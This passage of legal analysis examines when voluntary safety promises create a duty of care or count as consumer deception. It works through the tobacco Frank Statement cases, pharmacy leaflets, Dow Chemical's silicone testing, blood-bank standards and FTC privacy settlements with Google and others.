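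A Massachusetts case shows how a court can avoid deciding whether a promise creates a duty of care. The Daily Record (2017) reported that a Walgreens pharmacy told the family of Yarushka Rivera, who had epilepsy, that it would contact her doctor about an authorisation she needed for her medication. She did not get the drug and died after a seizure. The trial judge held that telling the family this did not by itself make the pharmacy responsible for ensuring that she received her prescription. The state's high court reversed six to one, according to Quarles' *Massachusetts' Court Creates a New Duty for Pharmacies to Notify Prescribers*, but it relied on the ordinary professional skill of pharmacists, which includes notifying the doctor, so the family did not need the promise to create the duty.

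The commentary to section 323 also allows a volunteer to stop helping at any time, unless the help has left the other person worse off. The Texas Supreme Court limits any duty to the particular task undertaken, and it applied that limit to a woman who had helped a man push a storage unit. According to the opinion reposted by Frank Giunta, she stopped when he told her to step away, so any duty she had ended then, and she was not responsible for how he finished unloading.

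The dispute about bare promises mattered little in *Evans* because the cigarette companies had set up their research committee and paid for research. The parties instead disagreed about whether any of this was a service to Marie Evans.

### The verdict

Evans started smoking in 1960. In depositions recorded before her death, she testified that people gave away free cigarettes at a playground in her Boston neighbourhood, and that she took them about fifty times. As an adult she smoked about thirty a day. After a heart attack in 1985, she tried to quit more than fifty times. She died in 2002, and her son filed the suit two years later.

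She was about six when the Frank Statement appeared. As the court reported it, her testimony was about the public debate over smoking in general, not the advertisement. She remembered the Surgeon General's report of 1964 but was not convinced, because there seemed to be "two sides to every story". That is roughly what the industry hoped smokers would think. It is weaker evidence that she relied on a promise of research, though a plaintiff could argue that the promise helped make the dangers of smoking seem unsettled.

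The jury found Lorillard liable on several theories. One was that in 1954 it had voluntarily undertaken to research the health hazards of smoking and to give the public accurate information about the results, and had performed that duty negligently. The others concerned the cigarettes' design, the lack of warnings, and the marketing and free samples. The jury awarded $50 million to Marie Evans's estate for her suffering, $21 million to her son for the loss of his mother, and $81 million in punitive damages. The trial judge left the punitive damages unchanged but cut the first two awards to $25 million and $10 million, and the son accepted the reduction.

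### Why the court found no undertaking

The Massachusetts Supreme Judicial Court held that even if Lorillard had broken the pledge, the pledge had not given it a new legal duty. The court reached this conclusion despite describing substantial evidence that the companies had a deliberate strategy of creating doubt about the health charges without denying them. It also noted that the industry's research committee had reaffirmed the pledge in 1958 and the Tobacco Institute had done so in 1977.

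The court thought the alleged duty was too broad because it would be owed to the public at large and would never end. The judges described what the son wanted as an "enforceable eternal promise" to research smoking and disclose everything found. They did not think an advertisement pledging to aid a research effort could create so large an obligation.

They contrasted the pledge with a leaflet that the same court had found to create a duty eleven years earlier, in Justice Cowin's opinion in *Cottam v. CVS Pharmacy* (2002). Robert Cottam collected the prescription drug trazodone from a CVS pharmacy in 1994. CVS's computers could print a long or a short leaflet on side effects. Cottam testified that he received the short one, which mentioned drowsiness and several unlikely effects such as fainting, but not priapism, a prolonged erection that needs urgent treatment. He developed priapism and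 waited about thirty hours to see a doctor, when he should ideally have gone within six. He was left permanently impotent. The jury awarded him $357,000, after a reduction for his share of the fault.

The court held that pharmacies generally have no duty to warn customers about side effects, because that is the doctor's job. But a patient could reasonably read the CVS leaflet as a complete list, so CVS had to take care to make it one. A label with a single warning would have been different, since nobody would take it for a full list. The scope of the duty depends on everything the pharmacy told the customer and what the customer could reasonably understand from it. (CVS had failed to raise this argument at trial, so the court could have ignored it. It answered anyway because the question was important to the industry and to patients.)

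In *Evans* the judges pointed out that a pharmacy meets or breaches its duty at the moment of sale. A jury can compare the leaflet with the known side effects and decide whether it was complete. A research pledge allows no similar comparison, so a jury would have to decide how much research a careful company would have paid for in, say, 1968, which studies it would have chosen, and what they would have found.

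### Testing the earlier rulings

The court also relied on precedent, saying that numerous courts had considered whether the Frank Statement created a duty and that, to its knowledge, all had decided it did not. The five rulings it cited seem less persuasive as a group given who sued and why they lost.

The best known of these decisions came from the Third Circuit in 1999 and is published on OpenJurist as *Steamfitters Local Union No Welfare Fund*. Union health funds sued tobacco companies to recover what they had spent on treating smokers. The court held that the funds' losses were too remote from the companies' conduct, and that this alone defeated every claim. It also rejected the claim of a special duty because, if a company's marketing counted as an undertaking to inform the public about known risks, every manufacturer that advertised would have that duty and would breach it with every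 important omission.

The funds in two other cases on the list, a 1998 decision by the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Kentucky and an earlier federal case in Massachusetts, were also seeking money they had paid out. Section 323 covers physical harm, so a health fund's financial loss is a poor test of it. Marie Evans, by contrast, had died of the disease the companies had promised to study.

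Trial courts also agreed less than the Massachusetts judges suggested. An appendix to the Third Circuit's opinion, reproduced by OpenJurist, lists at least four federal trial court rulings from 1998, two in New York and two in California, that let some claims of a special or assumed duty go forward against tobacco companies. One was in the union-fund suit *Laborers Local 17*, whose claims vLex sets out. The rulings show that several judges thought the theory worth hearing, but they are weak support for a duty. The judges were deciding whether the claims could proceed, an appeal was already pending in *Laborers Local 17*, and some of the claims may have rested on statements other than the 1954 pledge.

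The Iowa Supreme Court's decision is better authority because the plaintiff, Robert Wright, was a smoker. One of the questions a federal judge had asked the court was whether, under Iowa law, a manufacturer's advertisements or statements to customers could be an undertaking under section 323. Justice Ternus (2002), in *Wright v. Brooke Group Ltd*, agreed with the Third Circuit that marketing alone could not be, but recognised that Wright also alleged that the companies had promised to report "honestly and competently" on all research into smoking and health. The court held that even this promise was not a service to customers, since the companies had not undertaken to do anything specific for any particular person. It cited similar rulings going back to *Gunsalus v. Celotex* (1987), in which a federal court in Pennsylvania held that the research pledge did not commit a tobacco company to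 do research for individual smokers and inform them of the dangers.

Iowa has since changed its approach to negligence. In 2009 it adopted the Third Restatement's presumption that a general duty of care exists unless there is an exceptional reason against it, although its Supreme Court has often failed to apply the presumption (Smith, 2021, *A Dereliction of Duty*). A new plaintiff in Wright's position would have a somewhat stronger argument that a duty exists. But the presumption concerns conduct that creates a risk, and selling cigarettes does that more than promising to study them.

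### Does the fear about advertising fit this pledge?

The Third Circuit's worry makes sense for ordinary advertising. A slogan about smooth taste offers no service, and a court that based a duty to disclose on one would be rewriting product liability law. The research pledge was much more definite. A court could hold that it was an undertaking without ruling on slogans, because section 323 already excludes statements that do not offer a protective service.

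Courts have drawn that line for pharmacies. In *Cottam*, Justice Cowin wrote that a pharmacy that promises information "by way of advertising" may take on a duty to provide it completely. She cited a Michigan case, *Baker v. Arbor Drugs*, in which a pharmacy had advertised that its computer system would detect harmful drug interactions. The court allowed a patient who suffered such an interaction to sue. The *Evans* judges quoted other parts of *Cottam* but did not discuss this passage, the one most helpful to the smoker.

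The pharmacy in the Michigan case handled the patient's own prescriptions and was supposed to run them through the system, so its advertisement described a service that each customer would receive. Lorillard did nothing for Evans except sell her cigarettes. This difference seems a better ground for the result than the fear about advertising, and it is close to the Iowa court's reasoning.

It is not a complete answer, because a service can protect people the provider has never met. The Coast Guard's lighthouse in *Indian Towing* served any ship that passed. The worry about an eternal promise has a similar weakness, because nobody had promised to run the lighthouse for a fixed term either. The Supreme Court dealt with this by requiring the Coast Guard to keep the light working or give warning. If a volunteer can withdraw by telling the people who rely on the service, a duty under the Frank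 Statement would have lasted only until the companies openly gave up the pledge. The Massachusetts court did not consider this, even though it had just noted that the industry renewed the pledge in 1977.

The plaintiff's greatest difficulty is what the pledge promised. Its specific promise was to pay for research, and the companies did so. Evans needed a promise to tell smokers the results, but none of the sentences the court quoted contains one. The nearest is a much vaguer assurance, which the companies did not keep, that they "always will cooperate closely" with those who safeguard public health.

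Individual contact has continued to matter since *Evans*. Bexis (2023), on a blog critical of such claims, describes *Pietrantoni*, a 2022 decision by a federal court in Massachusetts. A patient had reported symptoms to two representatives of a drug company's patient-support programme, and alleged that neither told her to seek medical care or stop taking the drug. The judge applied section 323 and *Cottam* and let the claim proceed.

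### What survived the appeal

The son kept the reduced compensatory award of $35 million. It was based on the implied warranty of merchantability, a guarantee the law adds to a sale that the goods are fit for their ordinary use. A seller breaches this warranty if a defect in the product's design or warnings makes it unreasonably dangerous. The jury had found both kinds of defect, but the warning defect only for the years before 1970.

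To support the design claim, the son's experts proposed a cigarette with much less tar and too little nicotine to addict. Lorillard replied that ordinary smokers would not accept it. The court said the jury should judge the alternative from the viewpoint of an informed person who was not already addicted, because otherwise the most addictive products would be the hardest to challenge. The son did not have to prove that Lorillard intended any harm. This helps explain how he could succeed on safer designs when the federal government, which had alleged a deliberate decision not to use them, had failed.

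The industry's public statements still mattered to the warning claim. A manufacturer need not warn of an obvious danger, and Lorillard argued that the danger of smoking was obvious by 1960. The court thought this took "a bit of chutzpah", because Lorillard's chairman had sworn to Congress in 1994 that he did not believe smoking caused cancer or was addictive. The industry's campaign to create doubt was evidence that smokers did not know the risk. A broken safety promise may therefore be more useful to an injured customer as evidence in a product case than as a separate claim.

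The court vacated the punitive damages and ordered a new trial on them because the jury might have been punishing Lorillard partly for breaching a duty that did not exist, or for negligence that the trial judge had not properly explained.

### The consumer-protection claim

The trial judge herself had decided a separate claim under chapter 93A, the Massachusetts law against unfair or deceptive business practices. In her decision, published by FindLaw, she held that Lorillard had violated the statute partly by breaching its voluntary duty to report accurately on smoking. She awarded no extra money because it would have duplicated the jury's award.

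She also adopted more than 38 of Judge Kessler's findings from the federal racketeering case. She used offensive collateral estoppel, which can stop a defendant from contesting an issue it has already lost against someone else. The parties to the earlier case must have actually litigated the same issue, the court must have decided it in a final judgment, and the decision must have been essential to that judgment. A judge should also refuse to apply the doctrine where it would be unfair, and Lorillard pointed out that it had won many other trials.

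The Massachusetts Supreme Judicial Court held that the two cases raised different issues. Kessler had decided whether the companies deceived the public. Without the voluntary-duty theory, the remaining consumer claim depended on whether Newports were defective and negligently designed, which a finding of deception does not settle. The court added that the trial judge had never asked whether each finding was essential to Kessler's very long judgment. It sent the claim back to the trial judge to decide on the evidence from her own trial.

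The federal findings could still help some consumers. The son based the chapter 93A claim on warranty and the alleged duty. A plaintiff who pleaded deception directly would have a better argument that the issue was the same, but would still have to meet the other requirements and prove that the deception caused an injury.

### How a fraudulent promise can create no duty

The same difference explains why the federal fraud ruling is consistent with *Evans*. Everyone already has a duty not to deceive others deliberately, so the government did not need the Frank Statement to create one. It used the pledge as part of its evidence of a scheme. In *Evans*, however, the son needed the pledge to give Lorillard a new duty to conduct research with reasonable care and disclose the results.

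A company could breach one obligation without the other. If it sincerely promises research but does the work carelessly, it has not committed fraud, though it could be negligent if the promise created a duty. A promise of research meant only to keep people unsure about a known danger can be fraud even if nobody has a duty to fund the work.

The Iowa court answered a separate question about fraud in the same opinion. Justice Ternus wrote that a manufacturer has no general duty to tell its customers everything important, but must disclose enough to keep its own statements from misleading them. It must also correct a statement of fact that it later learns was wrong. An Iowa smoker could not sue over the research pledge as an undertaking, but could sue for fraud over the industry's assurance that cigarettes were not injurious to health if the smoker had justifiably relied on it.

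These rules leave a gap for sincere promises to the general public. A company that promises research in good faith, carelessly lets it lapse and makes no further claims about it has probably not committed fraud. Under *Evans*, it also owes no duty of care to the people who were counting on the results.

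## Dow Chemical and the blood banks: when safety work creates a duty

The smokers in *Evans* and *Wright* lost partly because paying for research into smoking was not a service to any particular smoker. Some companies and industry bodies are involved more directly, by testing another company's product or writing the safety rules that a whole industry follows. Courts are more willing to find a duty of care in those cases, though two state supreme courts disagreed within six months about the same company's research.

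### Work for one party that protects another

Section 323, the rule in the smokers' cases, covers a service to the person who is later hurt. Section 324A covers a service to somebody else. If a safety firm inspects a factory for its owner, for example, the people it protects are the workers. The firm is liable for physical harm to a worker if it should have recognised that the inspection was necessary for the workers' protection, if its carelessness caused the harm, and if one of three further conditions holds:

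- the carelessness increased the risk of harm;
- the firm had taken on a duty that the owner owed to the workers;
- the harm resulted from the owner's or the worker's reliance on the inspection.

In *The Parent Trap*, Rosenkrantz (1996) traces the rule to *Glanzer v. Shepard*, a 1922 New York case. A bean seller had hired a public weigher, who certified the beans at 11,854 pounds over their true weight. The buyer had no contract with the weigher, but the court held that the weigher also owed the buyer a duty of care.

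The condition about taking on someone else's duty is probably the most useful to plaintiffs in safety research cases. As in the smokers' cases, it is hard to prove that a tester who missed a hazard increased the risk. But if the tester took on part of the manufacturer's duty to its customers, the plaintiff does not have to prove increased risk or reliance. Rosenkrantz gives the example of a parent company that takes charge of safety training for its subsidiary's staff. A company that tests only its own products is not taking on anyone else's duty, so section 324A mainly concerns affiliates, consultants and trade bodies.

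The rule varies by state. In Massachusetts, an unpaid volunteer is liable only for gross negligence, which would protect many companies whose safety work is truly voluntary.

### Dow Chemical's silicone research

In 1943 Dow Chemical and Corning set up Dow Corning to develop silicones, and each took half the shares. Dow Corning had no toxicology laboratory until 1968. It sent its compounds to Dow Chemical, whose chief toxicologist, V.K. Rowe, also advised it without pay. Most of the tests concerned safe handling in factories. The Supreme Court of Nevada's *Dow Chemical Co. v. Mahlum* (1998) and the Supreme Court of California's *Artiglio v. Corning Inc* (1998) describe the work that later mattered to patients:

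| Date | Research | Finding | What happened to the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1948 | Article by Rowe and others | Silicones as a group had very low toxicity, though some caused irritation and inflammation | Published |
| 1956 | Joint study of a fluid equivalent to the one in later breast implants | The fluid spread through the bodies of dogs and a rat | Not published |
| 1957 | University of Miami feeding study, which Rowe designed | White blood cell counts fell in female rats; one compound affected livers | A second version left out that compound; the printed report omitted Dow Chemical's later observations on the livers |
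| 1967–70 | Outside laboratory's study of miniature implants in four dogs; Rowe was one of the advisers who recommended it | Chronic inflammation at almost all the sites after two years | A 1973 paper gave only six-month data, according to the plaintiffs' expert |
| 1970 | Dow Chemical's injections of the implant fluid into rats | The fluid reached the bone marrow; some females had lighter brains | Reported to Dow Corning but not to doctors or other scientists |

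Some of these results are less alarming than they look. The 1956 study did not examine whether the silicone harmed the animals, and the 1970 report concluded that the fluid had probably not caused the change in brain weight, because the change did not vary with the dose.

### Nevada upholds a verdict

Charlotte Mahlum received two Dow Corning breast implants in August 1985, after a mastectomy. One ruptured in 1993, and her surgeon could not remove about a tenth of the silicone. She developed seizures, numbness and memory loss. Dow Corning filed for bankruptcy in May 1995, so the trial that October went ahead against Dow Chemical alone. The jury awarded Mahlum and her husband about $4.15 million in compensation and $10 million in punitive damages.

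On appeal, the Supreme Court of Nevada rejected all the fraud claims. Fraudulent concealment requires a duty to disclose, which requires some relationship between the parties, and Dow Chemical had no dealings with Mahlum. Dow Chemical's greater knowledge of silicone was not enough to create that duty. Mahlum also had not proved that Dow Chemical knowingly helped Dow Corning deceive patients. The court therefore struck out the punitive damages too.

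The court upheld the compensation by three votes to two, under section 324A. It held that the jury could find that Dow Chemical had undertaken to test the safety of liquid silicone completely. Dow Corning owed its customers a duty to provide reasonably safe implants, and the jury could conclude that Dow Chemical had taken over part of that duty by doing toxicology for Dow Corning, which sold implants for six years before it had its own laboratory. The court also found enough evidence that Dow Corning had relied on Dow Chemical, although it also used other laboratories. Mahlum did not have to show that she had relied on the tests herself, and the court did not base its decision on increased risk.

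The court said Dow Chemical should have kept testing until it could reliably say whether the fluid was safe, and should have used its influence to stop sales in the meantime. If Dow Corning refused to stop, Dow Chemical should have withdrawn permission to use the "Dow" name on the implants. The court said it could also have published what it knew.

Justice Maupin pointed out in dissent that the Mahlums had conceded that Dow Chemical carried out its tests properly. A typical report warned that its conclusions covered only industrial handling and that any specific use would need further study. Rowe had also recommended long-term implant tests in 1967, which is hard to reconcile with a finding that Dow Chemical never advised such tests. Maupin feared that a laboratory testing one ingredient would now face "infinite liability" for every later product containing it.

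The majority answered that a consultant owes only the care its agreement calls for, and that Dow Chemical's control over Dow Corning went well beyond a consultant's role. It also accepted that scientists disputed whether implants caused diseases like Mahlum's, but thought the jury was entitled to believe her experts. Chief Justice Springer, who would have restored the punitive damages too, acknowledged that little epidemiological evidence supported a link. The decision is therefore much better authority on a tester's duty than on the dangers of silicone.

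### California finds no duty

California's court decided *Artiglio* by six votes to one in July 1998, before the Nevada ruling. It had no damages to review because the trial judge had granted summary judgment, which ends a case without a trial when no important fact is in dispute.

The Supreme Court of California accepted that Dow Chemical had undertaken toxicology research for Dow Corning, and that such research at least theoretically protects future patients. But the plaintiffs relied on work done from 1948 to 1959, and surgeons first used a silicone breast implant in 1962. The court thought any consequence for these patients was "exceedingly attenuated and remote" when Dow Chemical did the research. The company could not then have recognised the work as necessary for their protection, so it owed them no duty, and the court did not need to apply any of the three alternative conditions.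 The court also applied the usual rule that a volunteer may stop helping.

Justice Mosk dissented, arguing that the majority had defined the danger too narrowly. Doctors had been putting silicone into people since at least 1950, when a report described an artificial urethra. A silicone shunt for draining fluid from the brain followed in 1955. Dow Chemical may not have had breast implants in mind, but it knew of a class of people who would receive silicone implants, and that class included the plaintiffs.

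### Why the results differed

Much of the difference comes from the evidence. The Nevada jury heard about the dog and rat studies, which were done while implants were on sale, and Rowe testified that he knew the implants contained liquid silicone. The jury also heard that Dow Chemical sold the implants abroad through an Italian subsidiary, Lepetit, which received complaints from doctors about ruptures in 1973 and 1974. The California plaintiffs tried to add evidence about Lepetit on appeal, but the court refused to admit it.

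The judges also disagreed about the law. In a 1997 case about silicone jaw implants, a federal appeals court had ruled that Dow Chemical could be liable only if it had undertaken to ensure the safety of either those implants or Dow Corning's whole silicone range. California's court adopted similar reasoning. Nevada's followed a federal judge in Alabama, who thought it was enough that Dow Chemical knew manufacturers would use its results to develop products for the human body. The California judges decided the scope of the undertaking themselves, while the Nevada court left it to the jury.

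Mosk seems right about foreseeability. A toxicologist who studies how a fluid moves through the body, and knows that doctors want to implant it, can foresee harm to patients without knowing which organ will receive it. But the Nevada court's reasoning on breach is hard to accept as a general rule. It turned a duty to test carefully into a duty to stop another company's sales, which makes sense only if the tester can stop them.

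### The blood banks and AIDS

Trade bodies often do no testing themselves, but their recommendations can determine whether others do. William Snyder had heart surgery in New Jersey in August 1984 and received platelets infected with HIV. The blood bank that supplied them belonged to the American Association of Blood Banks (AABB), whose members collected about half of the nation's blood.

No direct test for HIV was available yet. In January 1983, scientists from the federal Centers for Disease Control had proposed surrogate tests, which detect a sign common among people with a disease. The most promising one detected antibodies to hepatitis B. In an agency study, 88 percent of gay men with AIDS tested positive, compared with an estimated 5 percent of healthy men outside the high-risk groups.

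The AABB opposed the test as unnecessary, costly and likely to exclude too many donors. Joseph Bove, who chaired its committee on diseases spread by transfusion, told the scientists that he was not convinced blood could transmit AIDS. A month earlier, he had written in an internal memo that his best guess was "an infectious agent able to be spread by blood". In a March 1983 press release, Bove assured the public that "every precaution is being taken".

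A jury found the AABB negligent for not recommending surrogate testing and held it responsible for 30 percent of Snyder's $1.35 million in damages, or $405,000. The Supreme Court of New Jersey upheld the award six to one in *Snyder v. American Association of Blood Banks* (1996). Rather than work through the conditions in section 324A, the court asked whether imposing a duty would be fair, given how foreseeable and severe the risk was, the relationship between the parties and the effect on the public.

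The AABB's power over its members was central to the case. It inspected and accredited blood banks, and New Jersey accepted its inspections in place of the state's own when renewing licences. The director of the blood bank that supplied Snyder called the AABB's standards "basically the Bible", and testified that the bank would have used a screening test if the AABB had recommended one. This testimony was unusually direct evidence of reliance, and it helped show that a different recommendation would have prevented the infection.

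The AABB argued that it had merely taken the wrong side in a scientific debate. The argument had some support, because no government agency had recommended surrogate testing, and the federal drug regulator had warned in April 1984 against adopting only the hepatitis test. The Supreme Court of New Jersey replied that a danger need only be foreseeable, not proved, for a duty to exist. This is convincing on duty, but it is less clear whether a careful association would have recommended that particular test by August 1984.

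A California appeals court reached the opposite conclusion about the AABB's conduct in the same period. According to the law firm Reed Smith (2000), the court held in *N.N.V.* (1999) that the AABB owed the plaintiff no duty, mainly because of doubts about foreseeability. The court added that the AABB would not have breached a duty even if it had owed one.

### Standards that members can ignore

Most trade associations have less power than the AABB had. According to *Trade Association Tort Liability*, a legal guide, courts in the earlier cases tended to excuse associations that could not make their members follow a standard. In *Howard v. Poseidon Pools* (1986), a New York court held that the National Spa and Pool Institute was not liable for its pool standards because it had no authority over the manufacturers. A New Jersey court also found no duty in *Meyers v. Donnatacci*, where a barbecue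 guest was paralysed after diving into the shallow end of a pool.

But manufacturers may follow a voluntary standard even if the group that wrote it has no formal authority over them, because customers and insurers expect them to or because they have no experts of their own. In 2000 a Washington appeals court held that the same pool institute owed consumers a duty of care when it wrote standards that manufacturers widely relied on. The institute's standards allowed a certain diving board on a certain size of pool. The institute had commissioned a study in the early 1970s that showed tall, athletic young men risked serious injury with that combination, but it did not change the standard to forbid it.

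These cases are easier to reconcile if control is treated as one way to prove that the association's advice influenced its members. An association that can expel members for ignoring a standard influences them. An association without that power may have just as much influence if its members copy whatever it publishes, but the plaintiff then needs evidence that they copied it.

### The welders' case

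Ernesto Solis, a Texas welder, alleged that manganese in welding fumes had damaged his nervous system. He argued that two manufacturers of welding rods, Lincoln and Hobart, had undertaken to research the danger and report the results. His evidence was mostly statements by their executives about company missions and responsibilities. Lincoln's chief executive, for example, said that a company should "do everything possible to protect the people who use those products".

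In *Solis v. Lincoln Electric Co.* (2006), the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Ohio rejected the claim. It reasoned that manufacturers already had a duty to warn of hazards and try to discover them, and that the executives had only acknowledged this duty. An internal policy of rigorous testing also would not have been an undertaking to report the results to customers. The judge noted that Solis had not shown that he received the mission statements or catalogues, let alone relied on them.

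*Solis* was a section 323 case, because Solis claimed that the companies had promised a service to welders directly, but it still helps explain the Dow Chemical decisions. General concern for safety is not a defined task, and research a company does for its own purposes is not necessarily a service to anyone else. The judge noted, however, that the companies' tests could be evidence for Solis's separate claim that they had failed to warn him.

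### What persuades a court to find a duty

Judges repeatedly consider whether the defendant controlled the hazard, although the text of section 324A doesn't require it. The Nevada court compared Dow Chemical with a landlord in an earlier case who had threatened to evict tenants unless they kept a vicious dog indoors or on a chain. The dog escaped through a broken gate and injured a child. The landlord could be liable because he had the power to enforce the demand and a record of using it.

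Dow Chemical's power was more doubtful. It held a third of the seats on Dow Corning's board, and a 1975 trademark agreement stated that the parent companies had controlled the quality of Dow Corning's products. But trademark owners commonly include such wording to protect their rights, and the head of Dow Corning's implant business testified that he had never heard of the agreement. The California judges found no sign that Dow Chemical had ever inspected anything under it.

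Courts are also more willing to find a duty when the defendant can tell whom its work is meant to protect. Severson & Werson, a California law firm, reports a later ruling that applied *Artiglio* to a safety consultant hired by an employer. The consultant should realise that its services protect the employees, so it can owe them a duty even if it has not taken on all of the employer's responsibilities. The workers at one company are a much smaller group, and easier to identify, than the future users of some 4,500 silicone products.

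A clearly defined task gives the plaintiff a standard for judging the work and limits the defendant's duty. A company that agrees to run a 90-day feeding study should have to run it competently and report it honestly, but it has not agreed to find out what happens after ten years. The plaintiff must then connect the work to the injury, and the most practical way is often to prove that somebody relied on it. A report that a manufacturer never read, or would have ignored, is unlikely to have changed what happened to the patient.

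### Does liability punish those who do the research?

Liability for voluntary safety work seems to give organizations a reason not to do it. Dow Chemical could have avoided the Nevada verdict by never testing silicone, and the AABB might have faced no claim if it had set no standards. The law firm Venable (2009) observed that plaintiffs often succeed against trade associations that set standards but have difficulty suing those that do not.

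In August 2002 the National Spa and Pool Institute filed for bankruptcy protection. Crowell & Moring, another law firm, attributed the filing to claims that the institute's standards had caused severe injuries. *Are trade groups liable when users are injured?*, a report on the filing in the newspaper The Vindicator, said that four new injury cases had not yet gone to trial and that the institute denied the claims.

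Justice Garibaldi argued in a dissent in *Snyder* that people who make safety rules for the public may become too cautious or refuse to serve, because they bear the whole cost of a mistake in court while the public receives most of the benefit when they are right. The law protects government officials from such suits for this reason. A former soldier infected by a transfusion at a military hospital in December 1983 sued the government for adopting the blood-screening standards issued that March, and lost because of this immunity. Garibaldi agreed that the AABB owed a duty to patients, but would have made it liable only for bad faith, since the unpaid volunteers on its committees were doing work similar to that of government officials.

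The majority had a good answer in the AABB's case. The AABB's members earned about $1 billion a year and had a financial interest in avoiding expensive tests. Unlike a government agency, the AABB made its decisions in private, and neither voters nor courts could review them. An organisation that gains from a lax standard already has a reason to choose one, and liability gives it a reason to choose a stricter one.

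The objection is also weaker for a manufacturer testing its own product. As *Solis* recognised, the manufacturer must try to learn about the hazards anyway, so staying ignorant would not protect it from liability. The objection is strongest for an outside laboratory paid a modest fee for a limited test, because the laboratory might have to pay for injuries caused by a later product without receiving any of the profits.

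Nevada's requirement to keep testing until the answer is clear creates the worst incentive. A worrying early result could oblige a tester to do more work, so some testers would skip the early test. A narrower duty to do the agreed work carefully, report bad results to the client and say clearly what remains untested would discourage less research. That duty would not have helped Mahlum much, because Dow Corning already had most of the results.

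Nobody in these cases produced evidence of the amount of research that liability prevents. In *Artiglio*, Mosk wrote that protecting researchers from suits might encourage good work but might also remove a deterrent to bad work, and that a court should not grant that protection without a study of the costs and benefits. He believed that no such study existed.

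## Google, Meta and Nike: broken promises as consumer deception

The smokers who sued for negligence over the Frank Statement lost because the companies' pledge had not created a duty of care towards them. Consumer-protection law forbids a business to mislead its customers even if it owes them no such duty. The main federal rule is section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act, which makes "unfair or deceptive acts or practices" in commerce unlawful. Congress added those words in 1938, after the Supreme Court ruled that the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) could not stop a misleading advertisement without showing that it hurt the advertiser's competitors.

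### The deception test

The Act doesn't define deception. In an October 1983 letter to Congressman John Dingell, the FTC explained how it applied the word, drawing on decades of its own decisions and court rulings. Under its test, a claim or omission is deceptive if it is material and likely to mislead a consumer who interprets it reasonably.

A company can mislead by implication. Kraft advertised, truthfully, that it used five ounces of milk in each cheese slice, but processing removed about 30 percent of the calcium. The FTC found that the advertisements implied a slice had as much calcium as the milk, and a federal appeals court upheld that finding in *Kraft v. FTC* (1992). Where an implied meaning is less obvious, the FTC requires outside evidence, such as a survey, that reasonable consumers would understand the claim that way. Leaving out a fact can also be deceptive if consumers need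 it to avoid being misled by what the company does say.

The FTC judges a claim by its overall impression on an ordinary consumer rather than on a contracts lawyer, as the law firm Kelley Drye puts it in its 2023 article *Those AI Commitments from the Tech Companies Aren't Just Voluntary*. If the company aims the claim at a particular group, such as children, the FTC considers how an ordinary member of that group would understand it. If a claim has two reasonable meanings and one is false, the company is liable for the false one. Careful drafting therefore protects a company less in a deception case than in a negligence case like *Byers*, where the judges read a promise of training narrowly and found no duty to teach safety.

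The FTC need not prove intent, physical harm or financial loss, so a company can be liable for an honest mistake. Consumers, however, cannot sue under the Act. In *Holloway v. Bristol-Myers* (1973), buyers of the painkiller Excedrin tried to sue over its advertising, but the D.C. Circuit held that Congress had left enforcement to the FTC.

The test is harder to apply to a promise about the future than to a claim about cheese, because a sincere promise is not false when the company makes it. The FTC has mostly avoided this difficulty because many of its cases concern privacy policies and help pages. These stay online and, like the label on the heater boxes, become false as soon as the company changes its practice. A pledge that a chief executive makes once, at a press conference, gives the FTC a weaker basis for a case unless the company keeps repeating it.

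### What Google told Safari users

Google's DoubleClick advertising network tracked people across websites with a cookie, a small piece of text that a site stores on a visitor's computer. Google offered a way to opt out, but told users of Apple's Safari browser that they did not need to use it, because Safari blocked third-party cookies by default and leaving that setting alone "effectively accomplishes the same thing".

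According to the FTC, Google placed the cookie on Safari users' computers anyway for several months in 2011 and 2012. Google used an exception in Safari's default setting to place a temporary cookie from the DoubleClick domain. Safari then accepted all other cookies from that domain, including the one Google had said Safari would block.

ITPro's *Google pays $22.5m to settle Apple Safari user tracking charges* reported Google's reply that the tracking was inadvertent and that it had collected no names, addresses or credit card data. Google also said that the help page dated from 2009, before Apple changed how Safari handled cookies. None of this is a strong defence to a deception charge. Intent is irrelevant, and a company that leaves a promise on its website after the facts have changed is still making it. The point about personal data might have helped Google argue that the promise was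 immaterial, but people who read instructions for avoiding a tracking cookie presumably care whether the instructions work.

Google faced a penalty because it was already under an FTC order. In 2010 it launched a social network, Buzz, which initially turned Gmail users' email contacts into lists that other people could see. The FTC charged that this broke Google's privacy promises. The resulting settlement order, which took effect in October 2011, barred Google from misrepresenting how much control people had over the collection of their information or whether it complied with any outside privacy programme.

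That second prohibition mattered because Google had said it belonged to the Network Advertising Initiative, an industry group whose code requires members to disclose what data they collect and how they use it. No law required Google to join, but once it was under the order, it could be penalized for falsely claiming to follow the code.

In August 2012 Google agreed to disable the cookies and pay $22.5 million, then the largest penalty the FTC had obtained for a violation of one of its orders. The FTC's chairman said companies that broke their privacy promises under such orders would pay "many times what it would have cost to comply". The sum was small for a company with billions in annual revenue, though the FTC had not shown that any Safari user lost anything.

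Google settled without admitting liability. One of the five commissioners, Thomas Rosch, dissented because the settlement let the company deny liability, which he thought arguably meant that the FTC could not call it in the public interest. A federal judge approved the deal that November. No court decided whether the help page was deceptive, or whether breaking an industry code would have been enough on its own to make Google liable.

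### False certificates and changed promises

From 2000, another voluntary programme, the US-EU Safe Harbor, let American companies receive personal data from Europe if they certified to the Commerce Department each year that they followed a set of privacy principles. The FTC has brought many cases against companies that falsely claimed to comply with this programme or its successor, Privacy Shield. Kelley Drye cites these cases as evidence that the FTC can enforce voluntary principles.

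Most of the Safe Harbor cases were easy to prove. In January 2014, for example, twelve companies settled charges that they had claimed to hold current certificates after letting them lapse. The FTC did not have to show that they had mishandled anyone's data. To prove that a certified company had broken the Safe Harbor principles, the FTC would have had to investigate the company's practices, and it did not allege such a violation until 2011, in the Buzz case. For safety promises, the Safe Harbor cases are therefore good authority against a company that falsely claims to have signed an industry code, but weaker authority against a signatory that follows the code badly.

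*Gateway Learning* (2004) concerned the seller of the "Hooked on Phonics" reading programme, which had promised in its privacy policy not to rent or sell customers' personal information without their explicit consent. In 2003 Gateway began renting this information, including children's ages and sexes, to marketers. It then rewrote the policy to permit this, and continued to rent out information that customers had provided under the old wording.

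The FTC called the original claims deceptive. By the time of the later rentals, the posted policy was accurate, so the FTC charged instead that applying the new policy to old customers was unfair. A practice is unfair if it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that its benefits do not outweigh. Gateway's customers could not avoid the injury because they had already handed over their details. The company settled, gave up the $4,608 it had earned from the rentals, and agreed to get consent before applying such changes to existing data.

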